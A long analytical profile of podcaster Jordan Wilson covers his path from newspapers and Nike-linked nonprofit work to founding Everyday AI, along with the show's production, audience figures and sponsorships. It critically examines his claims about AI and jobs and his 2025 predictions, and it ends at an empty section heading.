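# Jordan Wilson: from Chicago marketing agency founder to host of Everyday AI

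## What did Jordan Wilson do before he covered AI?

Jordan Wilson hosts Everyday AI, a weekday livestream, podcast and newsletter for people who use artificial intelligence at work. He launched it from Chicago in April 2023, gives keynote talks and has taught on Coursera, according to his guest biography for *Latest advances, opps and challenges re Generative AI with Jordan Wilson* on A Few Things with Jim Barrood. Before Everyday AI, he reported for newspapers, ran a nonprofit and founded Accelerant Agency, a small digital strategy company. Most of what follows is his own account, from podcast interviews and the short biographies that accompany his appearances.

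His show deals with generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video from a user's instructions. Wilson defined it similarly on the management podcast Partnering Leadership around the start of 2024, saying that a person enters a prompt and the system "creates something that wasn't there before". His examples were ChatGPT, which mainly takes in text and returns text, and Midjourney, which turns a written description into a picture. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Two other terms come from his earlier work. A digital strategy agency plans, and sometimes carries out, a client's online marketing, such as search, advertising, email and websites. A brand activation is a live event or community programme through which a company promotes its brand.

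### Newspapers

Wilson grew up in Freeport, Illinois, a small town about two hours west of Chicago. He said on Partnering Leadership that he was already a full-time journalist at 17, while still in high school, writing for the town's daily paper about 37.5 hours a week. He gave an earlier account in the spring of 2023, when Everyday AI was about 30 days old, on *The Unique Villain of Innovation w/ Jordan Wilson*, an episode of the startup podcast BIZ/DEV. He said then that he started at 17 but was perhaps 18 before he wrote "actual stories". He also freelanced as a teenager, which he counts as the first sign of an entrepreneurial streak.

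His last newspaper was the Chicago Sun-Times. He mentioned it to Partnering Leadership in passing, without dates, a job title or a beat.

He has given several figures for the length of his journalism career. On BIZ/DEV he said he worked full-time at newspapers for "five, six years, however long it was". On Partnering Leadership he said he had been a multimedia journalist for seven or eight years, and the show notes to Everyday AI's *AI Is Painful for Journalists, But Good for Journalism* (2025) give seven. The lower figure may count only full-time jobs, while the higher ones may include his student years. A profile on the recruiting site StrategyBrain offers some support for this. The site masks part of the name, but the profile's current job, founder of Everyday AI in Chicago since April 2023, matches his. It lists a bachelor's degree in journalism from Southern Illinois University Carbondale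 (2005 to 2008) and a master's in public affairs journalism from the University of Illinois Springfield (2008 to 2009). If the profile is his, he spent four of his journalism years at university. The dates also fit his account of spending ten years at a nonprofit before launching an agency in 2019, which would mean he left newspapers in about 2009.

Wilson told Partnering Leadership that in this period he "won ACP story of the year" and was "a Pulitzer fellow". The first is probably the Story of the Year contest of the Associated Collegiate Press, which honours student journalism in the United States. The prize is respected but has several winners a year. Associated Collegiate Press' *2023 Story of the Year* (2023) lists separate awards for breaking news, features, sports, editorials, columns and other categories. If he means this award, he won it as a student, but he mentions it straight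 after the Sun-Times in the interview, so a listener could easily take it for a professional prize. A Pulitzer fellowship is not a Pulitzer Prize, and he did not say who gave him the fellowship or for what. He attached no year or story to either honour, so both rest on his word. The phrase "award-winning multimedia journalist" has since appeared regularly in his publicity, for instance in the speaker biography for a December 2023 session, The AI Summit New York's *Jordan Wilson*.

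Wilson's newspaper years are easy to get wrong because another reporter shares his name. That reporter, profiled in Heavy.com's *Jordan J. Wilson*, covers professional football and baseball from St. Louis and has written for papers in Champaign, Springfield and Peoria. He also won a first-place award from the Illinois Press Association in 2018 for work at the Northwest Herald. By the podcaster's own account, he had left newspapers most of a decade earlier, so the award and those bylines belong to the other man. A third Jordan Wilson, described in Adobe's *Jordan Wilson* as the owner of a design studio in Portland, Oregon, could also be confused with the podcaster because he works in branding, which is close to the podcaster's later work in marketing.

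Wilson says he left because newspapers took up technology too slowly. On BIZ/DEV he recalled colleagues asking why anyone would put anything on the internet when it was so slow. He was excited by the web and they were not, and he summed up his frustration as "Y'all are moving so slow". He also thought most papers failed to move their advertising online in time. He was recalling this well over a decade later, and using it to argue that offices had decades to absorb computers and the internet but would have nothing like that long with AI. The story suits that argument, but he gave the same motive on both podcasts.

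### The nonprofit, Nike and Jordan Brand

Wilson then spent about ten years at a nonprofit, first as marketing director and later as executive director. He did not name it when he described the job on either podcast, and its identity remains unconfirmed. He said on BIZ/DEV that it "essentially became a community and activation agency for Nike and Jordan Brand", the Nike label built around the basketball player Michael Jordan. He called this "very weird" for a nonprofit.

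Wilson's accounts differ on how much of the decade he spent on this work. On BIZ/DEV he placed it in the last five years. On Partnering Leadership he said that he spent about ten years there and that most of his job was large, highly visible community events for the two brands. The five-year account fits better with the history of Jordan Brand Wings, the one programme he names. CYC's *Everyone Can Fly* (2025), an anniversary notice from a community partner in Charlotte, dates Wings to 2015, and five years before he founded his agency was about 2014.

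Wings is a youth programme that aims to give disadvantaged young people access to education and mentoring through more than 30 partner organisations around the world, according to Nike's *Jordan Wings* web page. CYC counts 28 partners, which work alongside Nike and Jordan Brand employees. Wilson describes the same role for his nonprofit, which Nike first brought in as a community partner for local events. He said the programme had a large presence in Chicago for years and that he worked on others elsewhere.

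Two Nike projects in Chicago give an idea of what such events look like, though nothing connects Wilson to either. In 2014 the city and Nike announced a second summer of free Saturday basketball clinics in public parks, which they expected to reach 10,000 children and create 150 jobs, according to *Mayor Emanuel, Chicago Park District Continue Partnership with Nike* (Chicago Mayor's Press Office, 2014). Four years later Nike turned a former church into a basketball venue where local young people could train, according to the fitness site aSweatLife (2018). Projects like these combine public service with advertising, and they need someone who can work with both the neighbourhood and the brand.

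Wilson's role grew over time. At first the nonprofit mostly sat in while Nike and a marketing agency planned an event. It then met with each separately, so he heard how each talked when the other was out of the room. Later the nonprofit ran events itself, and he handled design and messaging for Michael Jordan's community initiatives. Events in New York, Los Angeles and Atlanta could fall in consecutive weeks, often with several large agencies working at once. He regards this work as his training in marketing.

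By Wilson's own longer account, Nike was the partner of the charity that employed him. His short biographies reduce this history to a phrase. The one from The AI Summit New York says he worked "with companies like Nike and Jordan Brand" before he started his own company, and his guest profile on the podcast-booking site MatchMaker.fm lists the two brands in the same sentence as his work for small businesses. Neither mentions a nonprofit, so a reader could reasonably conclude that Nike had hired him, or his agency, as a consultant.

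According to the same profile, he has more than 20 years of experience in marketing, advertising and communications. If he moved into marketing in about 2009, that total must include his newspaper years, which can reasonably be counted as communications. Everyday AI's own page for the podcast mentions "20 years of martech experience" (marketing technology), which is harder to reconcile with his history. The wording leaves it unclear whether the 20 years refer to Wilson or to his company, which opened in 2019.

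### Accelerant Agency

Wilson says he officially started Accelerant Agency in 2019, while he was still finishing work for the nonprofit. He had no clients, no revenue and few useful contacts, because the Nike events had taken him all over the country and he had never built a network in any one city. He said on BIZ/DEV that most of his friends who had founded companies had left an employer with a large client already in hand. Wilson looked for clients by knocking on doors.

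He also offered to work for free, but found that this helped less than one might expect because people distrust marketers. He was still producing design work for Nike while he pitched to local businesses, and he said LeBron James was tweeting about one of the projects. Mentioning this was an obvious way to gain their trust, but he kept quiet because he wanted to sell strategy and advice, and wanted clients to value his own knowledge. He added that "maybe I was too proud". Most of his biographies now mention Nike and Jordan Brand.

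As part of the free work, he planned to give 100 consultations to small-business owners. He gave 72 and calls that a failure, though he also treats the consultations as the most useful thing he did. When the BIZ/DEV host asked him for three pieces of advice for founders, his first was to talk to customers. His second was to be able to explain why anyone should choose your company over a bigger one that does the same thing. His third was to keep changing the product based on customer data, then ask customers again.

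The pandemic arrived within months of Wilson going full time. Lockdowns hit his agency particularly hard because its main selling point was that he met clients in person. A small business that hired a large or offshore agency might never meet the person in charge, but Wilson would come to the office the next day to go through its advertising campaigns. He said on BIZ/DEV that the agency survived, but did not explain how it replaced this advantage. He named surviving after starting from nothing as his biggest accomplishment.

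By spring 2023, Accelerant had three people in the Chicago area and a handful of contractors, depending on the project. The three worked in the office two or three days a week and from home the rest. When asked how he kept up a team culture, Wilson said "I suck at it" and mentioned lunches, coffee-shop mornings and an indoor golf outing.

The agency served small and medium-sized businesses, and its work came in two parts. The first was strategy and consulting. The second, which only some clients took, was carrying the strategy out:

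- writing content and running advertisements on digital platforms
- search engine optimisation, which means getting a site to rank higher in search results
- conversion rate optimisation, which means getting more of a site's visitors to buy or sign up
- email marketing

Wilson said he tried to avoid the second part where he could. He preferred to teach a client's own staff, since building a website or running a campaign had become much easier over the previous ten years.

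He distinguished the agency from rivals mainly by what it did before a project began. Many marketing firms promise a set number of leads, or potential customers. He conceded that they can deliver them, because Google and Facebook make it simple to reach the easy ones, but he objected that those leads are often poor. He compared the approach to a crash diet, after which most of the weight comes back.

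Wilson said Accelerant began by studying a client's competitors, including every ad they had ever run on Google and Facebook, their offline marketing, and their backlinks, the links from other websites that help a page rank in search. It also checked search volume to gauge how many people were looking for a given product or service. The agency used this research to work out where the client could compete and how soon. One part of a market might be open within three months and another in 18, so the client could begin with the first while preparing for the second. If a business was already first or second in its area and hoped to double its revenue, the search data might show too little demand, and Wilson said he turned such clients away, even if they had been referred to him.

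He said this preparation often took hundreds of hours, and that he was not exaggerating. That is a lot for a firm of three, since two hundred hours is five weeks of full-time work for one person. He did not say whether the client paid for it. The method is sound and fairly ordinary, since competitor research is a standard part of marketing. The amount of research would set Accelerant apart, but his description is the only evidence for it.

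The agency's results are no better documented. A blurb from 8 March 2023, in Podknife's *Creating a Digital Strategy for Your Business with Jordan Wilson* (2023), credits the "boutique" agency with helping grow dozens of companies by "reverse-engineering their digital strategy". It names none of them and gives no figures for sales, traffic or leads. It is also unclear whether the dozens include any of the 72 owners who had a free consultation. No client's own account has surfaced, which is common for a very small agency because its customers have little reason to publish anything. The quality of the work therefore remains unclear.

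Wilson never meant to stay in that business permanently. In his business plan, he had predicted that a change in technology would overtake traditional marketing. By late 2020 or early 2021, the agency was using tools built on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Around the start of 2024, he told Partnering Leadership that he had been scaling the agency back for about a year and a half to invest in the media company. Taken literally, that means he began scaling back in mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT came out and well before the first episode of Everyday AI.

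## How did Everyday AI begin, and how did it find an audience?

### From a business plan to a daily show

Wilson traces Everyday AI to the prediction in his agency's business plan, which he wrote years before ChatGPT existed. On BIZ/DEV he dated the plan to 2018 and said he had not known that the technology would be AI. On Partnering Leadership he dated it to 2017 and said he had meant to invest in ordinary marketing for perhaps five years. *Strategy, Consistency, and Focus* (Chipo, 2024) gives the earlier date some support, quoting him as saying that he built the agency's website in 2017, two years before he officially started the company. He gave both accounts of the plan from memory, after ChatGPT's success had made the prediction look good.

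The change he was waiting for reached the agency in late 2020 or early 2021, when Wilson's team began using GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. They used it through two writing tools built on it, Copy.ai and Jasper (then called Jarvis). He told BIZ/DEV that when he tried it he thought, "I'm not good at writing anymore". Even so, he said in Leveraging AI's *Everyday AI Business Efficiency*, an interview from April 2024, that people wrote much of the agency's content and used AI for research, outlines and filling gaps. He thought AI was not yet good enough to do the rest.

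He didn't make a show about any of this for more than two years. On 8 March 2023, over three months after ChatGPT came out, a podcast blurb on Podknife still described him only as an agency founder with advice on digital strategy. The first episode of Everyday AI came out on 25 April, according to the podcast directory Pod Engine.

Everyday AI began as a side project. Wilson explained why he started it in *Learning and Leveraging AI with Jordan Wilson* (2023), a podcast from the accounting and advisory firm EisnerAmper. He had looked at other AI newsletters and found that they mostly listed ten new tools at a time or explained long technical studies. He thought office workers wanted neither. He had also seen a lot of bad advice about how to use large language models after ChatGPT's release. He concluded that no one was trying to help "the everyday person". That is a strong claim to base on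 a look at rival newsletters, but it gave the show a clear audience.

The side project soon took over. By September 2023, when he recorded the EisnerAmper interview, Wilson was spending much of his time on it.

### How he makes an episode

The show airs live at 7:30 a.m. Chicago time, and viewers can send in questions during it. Wilson told Partnering Leadership that the livestream is a "super underrated" way to learn, and asked where else a viewer could question a senior director at Microsoft about using its Copilot assistant at work. He also wanted the show to sound different from other AI podcasts, many of which he called "kind of scripted" in the interview that Chipo wrote up.

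His team then turns the recording into a podcast episode and a blog post, and promotes it in the free newsletter, which also explains how readers can apply what they heard. One conversation of 20 to 40 minutes supplies most of the day's material. To keep this manageable, the team listed each step in a spreadsheet, along with the tools and time it needs. About once a month, they reviewed the list for steps that took more time than they were worth. Wilson said most companies only pay this much attention to their processes after they succeed.

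AI does part of the work before and after the broadcast. On Leveraging AI, Wilson described his routine as of April 2024, when he got up at about 5:30 on the day of the interview:

- He pasted a link to a Google News search into a long-running ChatGPT conversation that he had taught what he cares about. In the example he gave, it picked 12 stories out of about 50 and summarised each.
- He used a browser extension called Voilà to condense individual articles, with a saved prompt asking it to write like a reporter covering AI.
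- He used Castmagic, a tool for working with recordings of podcasts and meetings, several times a day.

In the first step, ChatGPT could have left out important stories before Wilson saw them if it had lost his instructions. He explained that a conversation could hold only about 26,000 words and that users needed to check whether it still had their instructions. But he then said he hadn't checked this conversation and was assuming it did.

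By 2026 he had moved much of this work to AI agents, which use other software to carry out multi-step tasks. In an episode about his nine most-used tools and workflows, which Everyday AI repeated in October, he described agents that sort his messages and an automation that analyses the show's statistics every day. He also uses Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Codex to plan episodes, and has built his own dictation app, Parrot.

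### The week, the guests and the Start Here Series

Most weekdays now have a theme. Monday is for "AI News That Matters", a summary of the past week. Tuesday has been for opinion, under the title "Hot Take Tuesday". On Wednesdays Wilson demonstrates a product on screen. Thursdays vary more and may include an interview or a closer look at a single launch. Fridays cover new features that listeners can try immediately, in a segment Wilson still described as new in May 2026.

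The episode list around Everyday AI's *New Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) shows a typical week, that of 8 June 2026. On Monday Wilson covered Apple's AI plans and the idea of the US government taking stakes in AI companies. On Tuesday he asked whether Apple's new Siri was useful or "marketing fluff". On Wednesday he explained how to build internal company websites with Codex, and on Thursday he went through the drawbacks of Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. The episodes ran for between 32 and 48 minutes.

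In the early months, Wilson's guests included experts and small-business owners. He thought the owners had some of the most useful examples because they faced less bureaucracy. Guests from large companies soon followed, and by early 2024 he could name IBM, Nvidia and Microsoft among their employers. The podcast database Rephonic lists more recent guests from LinkedIn, Cloudflare, Starbucks and Cisco, including Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer.

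Wilson created the Start Here Series, a course in podcast form, because a daily news show is hard to join halfway through. It began with episode 691, Everyday AI's *Generative AI*, in about January 2026. That first volume covers how large language models work, how widely companies use them and how to measure whether they pay off. Later volumes cover subjects such as open-source models, the security risks of AI agents and getting staff to change how they work. The episodes are free, and the whole series is available in a Spotify playlist or through the Inner Circle, a free online community that also lets Wilson reach listeners directly.

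The series had reached volume 26 by late May 2026, and Wilson has reused it heavily since. *2026 LLM Cheat Code*, published on 22 September as episode 867 of Everyday AI, has the same title as episode 786, which appears in the same episode list as *Claude Opus 4.8, New Copilot Studio Agents, ChatGPT Agent Updates*. Episodes 859 to 867 cover volumes 18 to 26 in order, so the September run was probably all repeats, although their titles do not mark them as such. The five episodes from 15 to 21 October are all labelled as replays. Wilson still published something every weekday during these periods, but it was often not a new show.

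### How the audience grew

Wilson said on EisnerAmper that the growth did not surprise him, because he was following the advice he gave his agency's clients. That advice was to publish good material every day, get the technical side of search optimisation right and pay for the right kinds of promotion. He did not say how much he spent on promotion or how many listeners it brought in, so it is difficult to tell how much of the early growth came from daily publishing, the part of the method he talks about most.

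Wilson's appearances on other people's podcasts also helped publicize the show. His profile on Matchmaker.fm invites people to come on his show or have him on theirs. The hosts of the EisnerAmper podcast and Leveraging AI had been his guests before they interviewed him. Such exchanges are common in podcasting, but they mean that much of the published material about Wilson comes from friendly hosts.

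LinkedIn is the show's main meeting place outside its own website. The notes for most 2026 episodes link to a LinkedIn post where listeners can discuss that day's subject, and include an invitation to connect with Wilson personally. The site suits a show about work because many of the people he wants to reach already use it professionally. In an interview written up by Chipo, Wilson said some viewers had met in the livestream comments and gone on to start companies together. He wanted to build a place on his own site where this could happen more often, and the Inner Circle appears to be the result.

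YouTube's part in the growth is much less clear. The same episode notes do not link to a channel, and in the April 2024 interview Wilson talked about using YouTube to learn. He had Gemini summarise videos of an hour or more before deciding how to watch them.

The published figures are a mixture of Wilson's own claims and counts from podcast directories:

| Date | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
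| December 2023 | "Top 10 tech podcast on Spotify" | Wilson's speaker biography, The AI Summit New York |
| January 2024 | "Consistently a top 10 tech podcast on Spotify" | Wilson, quoted by Chipo |
| January 2024 | 100,000 downloads in less than a year | Chipo, writing for a company whose software Wilson uses |
| Undated | Top 150 US technology podcast, out of 89,000 | Wilson's profile on Matchmaker.fm |
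| April 2025 | No. 167 in Technology, country not stated | Podcast directory listing for Everyday AI |
| About May 2025 | 522 episodes | Show page for Everyday AI |
| About January 2026 | 693 episodes; 4.5 stars from 1,800 ratings | Rephonic's listing for Everyday AI |
| Late March 2026 | 743 episodes | Podcast host's page for Everyday AI |
| 11 June 2026 | Episode 796 | Audible's listing for Everyday AI |
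| 21 October 2026 | 886 episodes | Radio.de's listing for Everyday AI |

The episode counts are the most reliable of these figures. They average just under five a week over three and a half years, so Wilson has kept to his weekday schedule almost without a break, if repeats count.

The chart positions are harder to interpret. A rank applies to one chart, in one country, on one day, and a burst of new followers can raise a show's rank even if its regular audience is small. Wilson's Spotify claim and the lower position from April 2025 could therefore both be accurate. Chipo also quotes him calling Everyday AI "technically the number one AI centric podcast", but doesn't name the chart he meant.

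The download figure gives a better idea of the audience's size. By late January 2024 the show had run for 39 weeks, or about 195 weekday episodes. If it had only just passed 100,000 downloads, it averaged roughly 500 an episode. That is respectable for a new business podcast, but lower than "top 10" might suggest. The figure leaves out people who watched live or only read the newsletter, and the audience has probably grown since then.

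The 1,800 ratings also suggest a sizeable following, because most listeners never rate a podcast. Reviewers praise Wilson's energy and practical advice, though some would like less chat at the start. One five-star review complains that he sounds like a news anchor who treats everything as breaking news.

Rephonic offers its estimates of listeners per episode only to paying customers. None of the sources in the table gives the number of newsletter subscribers or of LinkedIn or YouTube followers. Wilson tracks his numbers closely and demonstrated an "audience momentum dashboard" on the show in June 2026, so he could probably provide these figures.

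### Sponsors, teaching and the agency

Almost everything Everyday AI offers the public is free. Wilson has not published revenue figures, but the visible sources of income are advertising and work for companies. On Partnering Leadership he said he was getting into strategic consulting, and a few months later the host of Leveraging AI introduced him as running an AI consulting agency alongside his marketing agency.

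Teaching brings in clients as well as listeners. In 2025 Everyday AI advertised a free ChatGPT course called Prime Prompt Polish, and by 2026 it was promoting the Start Here Series in its show description instead. According to Wilson's speaker biography for The AI Summit New York, he has taught the basics of prompting to thousands of people, from small-business owners to executives at Fortune 100 companies. His talk there, on 7 December 2023, was about getting ChatGPT to "sound like you", which suited his background as a journalist and marketing agency owner. He has also taught on Coursera, according to his guest biography on Jim Barrood's podcast, but it is unclear how many people took the course or what it paid.

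Advertising raises the question of how independent his reviews are. In early May 2026, the notes for all eight Everyday AI episodes listed on Apple Podcasts included the line "Finance AI That You Can Trust", with a link to Sage, which sells accounting software. One of the eight had nearly the same title as the advertisement, "AI You Can Trust". It was an interview with Jeremiah Edwards, the head of Sage AI, from the company's Sage Future event, and they discussed trust in financial AI and new features in Sage's Copilot.

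The notes name Edwards's employer, but they do not list Sage as a sponsor or indicate whether it paid for the interview or for Wilson's trip to the event. Wilson may have explained this in the recording. If he did not, the episode is best treated as promotional, even if its advice is sound.

Adobe is a less certain case. In the September 2026 feed that includes Everyday AI, the timestamps for an episode on open-source AI show segments about Adobe's Firefly AI Assistant at the start and in the middle. Firefly has little to do with the episode's subject, and the placement looks like advertising, but the written notes do not label it as such.

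Many other guests work for companies that sell AI products, including Microsoft, Cisco and Cloudflare. Michael Walrath, the chairman and chief executive of Yext, came on Everyday AI to discuss how brands should prepare for AI search. Yext sells software for managing how brands appear in search. Listeners therefore often hear about a problem from someone who sells the solution, though this doesn't prove that any guest paid to appear.

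Wilson sometimes criticizes products. In June 2026 he listed four major drawbacks of Claude Fable 5, and in a comparison of nine ways to make slides he pointed out invented information in the results from Gamma and Canva. These reviews are good evidence that he does more than repeat company announcements, but weaker evidence of how he treats sponsors, because nothing shows that Anthropic, Gamma or Canva was advertising with him at the time. An equally tough review of Sage's software would be more convincing.

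It is also unclear whether Accelerant Agency still takes clients. In April 2024 Wilson was still describing work for clients, including blog posts and search optimisation. In about January 2026 he wrote in the notes to Everyday AI that using, building with and teaching AI was "literally my only job" and had been for three years. That period includes April 2024, so the two statements are hard to reconcile unless he counts the agency's use of AI tools as part of that job.

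The podcast's description still called Wilson the owner of a digital strategy company in October 2026. But it also listed Bard, a name Google dropped in early 2024, so he may not have updated it. The agency has probably stopped taking ordinary marketing work, though he has not announced its closure in any of these interviews or notes. He may still use the company for AI consulting.

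## What has he told businesses about AI, jobs and risk?

### Jobs

Wilson expects AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. He addressed the question "Will AI Take Your Job?" in episode 1 and returned to it for the show's first anniversary in Everyday AI's *Will AI Take Our Jobs?* (2024). In May 2023 he told BIZ/DEV that companies were cutting thousands of jobs "instantly because of AI". As an example, he said BuzzFeed had laid off its editorial staff and then found that AI-generated content performed 40% better, but he did not explain what the 40% measured.

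Wilson mainly disputes the popular saying that AI won't take your job, but someone using AI will. He told EisnerAmper in September 2023 that it was false and that business leaders used it as "a security blanket". On Partnering Leadership a few months later, he conceded that a worker who ignores AI may well lose out to one who uses it. But he objects that the saying suggests one person replaces one other, so a department that learns AI has nothing to fear. Wilson puts the ratio between two to one and 20 to one, depending on the work. If he is right, most of a department can be surplus even if everyone in it learns ChatGPT.

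Wilson's ratio describes only how much more each person can produce, so it implies job losses only if demand for the work stays fixed or grows more slowly than output per person. Suppose ten people write 100 reports a month, and AI lets each of them write 20 instead of ten. If customers still want 100 reports, five people can do the work and the other five lose their jobs. If reports get cheaper and customers order 150, the company needs seven or eight people. If they order 200, it keeps all ten.

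At 20 to one his pessimism is easier to defend, because few markets grow twentyfold. But that ratio is hard to reconcile with another figure from the same interview. Wilson cited a McKinsey study which, as he remembered it, found that generative AI could help with up to 60% of most people's tasks. Even if those tasks filled 60% of the working week and AI did them instantly, a person would still have to do the other 40%, and so could do the work of two and a half people at most. For one person to do the work of 20, AI would have to take over 95% of the job. Wilson thinks AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, will get closer to that. In 2023 he told EisnerAmper that agents "aren't fantastic right now" but that companies were raising hundreds of millions of dollars to build ones that would do much of today's knowledge work.

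The economist Ben Jones makes a more hopeful case in Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*. He argues from the history of innovation that automation always leaves bottlenecks only people can clear, and that this remaining work can pay well. He allows for one scenario in which the pattern fails, which involves mediocre AI rather than superintelligence. His argument is a good reply to the 20-to-one figure, but it depends on AI leaving such bottlenecks too.

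Wilson and his newsletter have shared mixed evidence about employment. In January 2025 he said on the show that new software development jobs had fallen in 2024, for what he thought was the first time, and that computer science graduates were struggling to find work. That December, Everyday AI's *2025 AI Roadmap Rewind Part 2* (2025) linked to a report that jobs exposed to AI were growing faster, "at least for now". Both could be true, because companies can hire fewer beginners while the wider occupation grows. Neither claim isolates the effect of AI, and the second fits poorly with a forecast that AI will displace far more jobs than it creates.

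Wilson also believes that public companies have a financial reason to cut staff. "Wall Street hates employees", he told EisnerAmper, and he claimed that share prices soar whenever a company lays off thousands. He offered no figures, and "whenever" is too strong, since layoffs often come with bad results. The incentive still matters to his argument, because a company under pressure from shareholders may use AI to cut its payroll even when it could use the time saved to win more work.

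By spring 2024 he was discussing Elon Musk's prediction that all jobs would eventually be optional. According to *Will AI Make Your Job Optional* (2024), the law firm Loeb & Loeb's short notice of the episode, Wilson doubted that jobs would become entirely optional but expected the job market to change drastically.

His advice to employers is less gloomy than his forecast. On Partnering Leadership, he said that before a company uses AI on a large scale, it should ask "What happens if it works?" If AI does half of everyone's tasks, managers need to have decided what staff will do with the time saved. He suggested new areas of business and more personal service for customers. Companies that followed this advice would weaken his forecast by creating extra demand, which his ratio leaves out.

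### Choosing tools and writing rules

Wilson tells companies to set AI tools aside at first and have staff record how they spend their time for a week, by hand or with tracking software. Staff sort that time into categories such as meetings, reading, research and writing, then look for a tool that helps with the category that takes longest. He thinks most people do this backwards, picking an impressive tool first and then looking for a use for it.

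The next step is a 30-day trial of a single use. The company picks from two or three reputable services, trains the team and sets a measurable target, either higher revenue or lower costs. Wilson contrasted this with the usual corporate process, in which a company might test ten systems over six months, spend three more months choosing one and then sign an 18-month contract. He also advised against using the first trial to enter a new line of business, such as starting to make videos just because AI video tools exist.

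This advice is sensible and easy to follow, but hours saved are easier to count than mistakes, some of which take more than a month to surface. By June 2026 Everyday AI was recommending a fuller test, in which companies run ten slow or expensive workflows through a new model and score each for quality, completion rate, checking time, cost and time saved. The newsletter separately suggested working out a "cost per useful answer", where a company compares the new model with its usual one on its own files and asks whether it would pay much more for the new model's answers.

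In 2023 Wilson also wanted every big company to appoint a chief AI officer. He told EisnerAmper that the heads of marketing, technology and information could not take on the job because their normal workload would keep growing. That is a reasonable point about workload, but it does not establish that the job needs its own top executive. Wilson sells AI strategy and training, so he has an interest in companies treating AI as a separate subject.

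Wilson coined the term "second computer AI" for what employees do when their company bans generative AI. They open ChatGPT on a personal computer or phone, then copy the answer into a work email or document. The company still faces the same risks but knows less about them. Wilson therefore called a ban "probably the worst thing you can do" and recommended adopting an imperfect AI policy now and changing it later.

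He wants managers to write that policy with the people who already use the tools, including those using a second computer, and to ask staff why and how they use AI and what they gain. Rules made this way are more likely to fit the work, and staff are more likely to follow them. He did not address the practical problem that employees who have been breaking a ban have little reason to admit it unless the company first promises not to punish anyone.

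Wilson said companies should first decide which documents are confidential, sensitive or proprietary and keep those out of generative AI systems. Even internal training material needs checking, because one manual may mix harmless instructions with trade secrets. He warned that anything typed into ChatGPT could be used to train its models. He made no exception for the enterprise versions, although he had mentioned them to EisnerAmper a few months earlier and large employers were most likely to buy them.

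### Two claims from September 2023

Wilson told EisnerAmper that companies had "18 months tops" to adapt to generative AI, whereas they had a comfortable decade to adapt to social media and marketing automation. Later in the interview he said "two years max". He predicted that companies that missed the deadline would lose business quickly or sell themselves to smaller rivals.

Sixteen months later, his newsletter article *The Complete AI Business Revolution* (Everyday AI, 2025) said 35% of companies were not using generative AI and predicted that they would have to "adapt or die". By December 2025, even the two-year limit had passed. That month, he interviewed Cisco's president about slow adoption in the Everyday AI episode *The 3 Big Obstacles Holding AI Adoption Back*. Another episode covered companies that bought AI but didn't train anyone.

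The claim therefore failed as a deadline. Many companies were still adapting after it expired, and Wilson has not pointed to a wave of failures or forced sales among them. Slow companies may still suffer from the delay over a longer period. However, he never defined "adapt", so a company that bought ChatGPT accounts and barely used them could be counted as having adapted or not.

Wilson's second claim was that Microsoft Copilot, the assistant Microsoft was about to add to Windows and its office programs, would affect businesses far more than any other generative AI tool, and "probably" more than all of them combined. He reasoned that people were using AI in separate programs that could not share information, and that an assistant built into the operating system would connect them. He said that by November or December 2023, people would be able to work so differently that it would feel strange.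 He owned four Macs and planned to buy a Windows PC just for Copilot.

Wilson's own later coverage does not support his claim that Microsoft's Copilot would have a larger effect than everything else combined. In December 2025, Everyday AI's *2025 AI Roadmap Rewind. Part 1 of 2* (2025) reported that the Spanish bank BBVA was giving ChatGPT Enterprise to 120,000 staff. Two days later, the newsletter named Claude Code and GitHub Copilot as examples of AI agents that were making a lot of money. GitHub Copilot is also a Microsoft product, but it helps programmers write code and is separate from the office assistant Wilson had praised. In June 2026, Everyday AI advised companies to compare Anthropic's latest model with versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. These reports don't measure Copilot's total use, and Microsoft may have sold a great deal of it, but they are enough to rule out so large an effect,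 at least for the companies Wilson follows. He was right that AI would become more useful once it could work across several programs, but Microsoft was not the only company to build that.

### The 2025 predictions

In January 2025 Wilson made 25 predictions for the year, five a day from Monday to Friday, as laid out in Everyday AI's *2025 AI Predictions* (2025). He reviewed them in two episodes that December. Going by the newsletter versions, he judged 21 correct, two partly correct and two wrong. These six show how he graded:

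| January prediction | Evidence in December | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Managing groups of AI agents becomes a popular job | Walmart and KPMG advertise for "AI Agent Architects" | "Absolutely nailed" |
| Public companies advertise jobs for AI agents | Two companies reportedly count agents' computing costs as digital employees; a startup posts a job for agents only | "Becoming standard practice" |
| Universal basic income becomes a mainstream topic, but does not happen | A bill in Congress; a permanent programme in Cook County, Illinois | "Probably off" |
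| One prompt produces a five-minute HD video | Kling AI reaches three minutes by extending clips | "Just barely missed" |
| The first big copyright case is decided | Anthropic settles with authors for $1.5 billion | "Nailed it" |
| AGI arrives and nobody notices | GPT-5.2 does well on a test of professional tasks | "It happened" |

The first grade is fair, but the second is far too generous. Wilson predicted that public companies would post jobs marked "Humans Need Not Apply", but the only such advertisement in the review came from a startup. Counting computing costs as employees is a change in bookkeeping, and two reported cases do not show that it is standard practice.

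Wilson graded his prediction about basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, more harshly, although the evidence for it was better. The bill in Congress cited job losses from AI, which is close to what he had predicted. He may have marked himself down because he had expected families to discuss the idea at dinner, and a bill doesn't prove that they did.

Wilson's copyright prediction changed between January and December. In his spoken summary in Everyday AI (2025), he said the first big case would be "decided", but in the December newsletter, he recalled predicting that an AI company would settle to avoid a ruling. He may have explained this in the original episode.

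AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though there is no agreed test for it. Wilson set a high standard in January 2025 in Everyday AI's *AI's Technical Leaps*, which required one system to be better than "almost all humans at almost all knowledge tasks". The December review relied on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, on which GPT-5.2 Thinking tied with or beat human experts 74.1% of the time. That result was impressive, but it included ties, and the experts still won about a quarter of the comparisons. The review also switched to an older definition from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

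Wilson's AGI prediction was hard to disprove because of how he worded it. He had said that people would keep changing the definition of AGI and fail to notice when it came, so any denial in December that it had arrived could count as proof that he was right.

None of the 25 predictions put a number on job losses. The closest was that AI-generated influencers would start to replace human ones. He graded it as true partly because of a report that the trend was "set to wipe out" 80% of the human industry, but that report is also a forecast, so it cannot confirm his. The predictions he graded did not include his central claim, that AI will displace more jobs than it creates.

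### Regulation and loss of control

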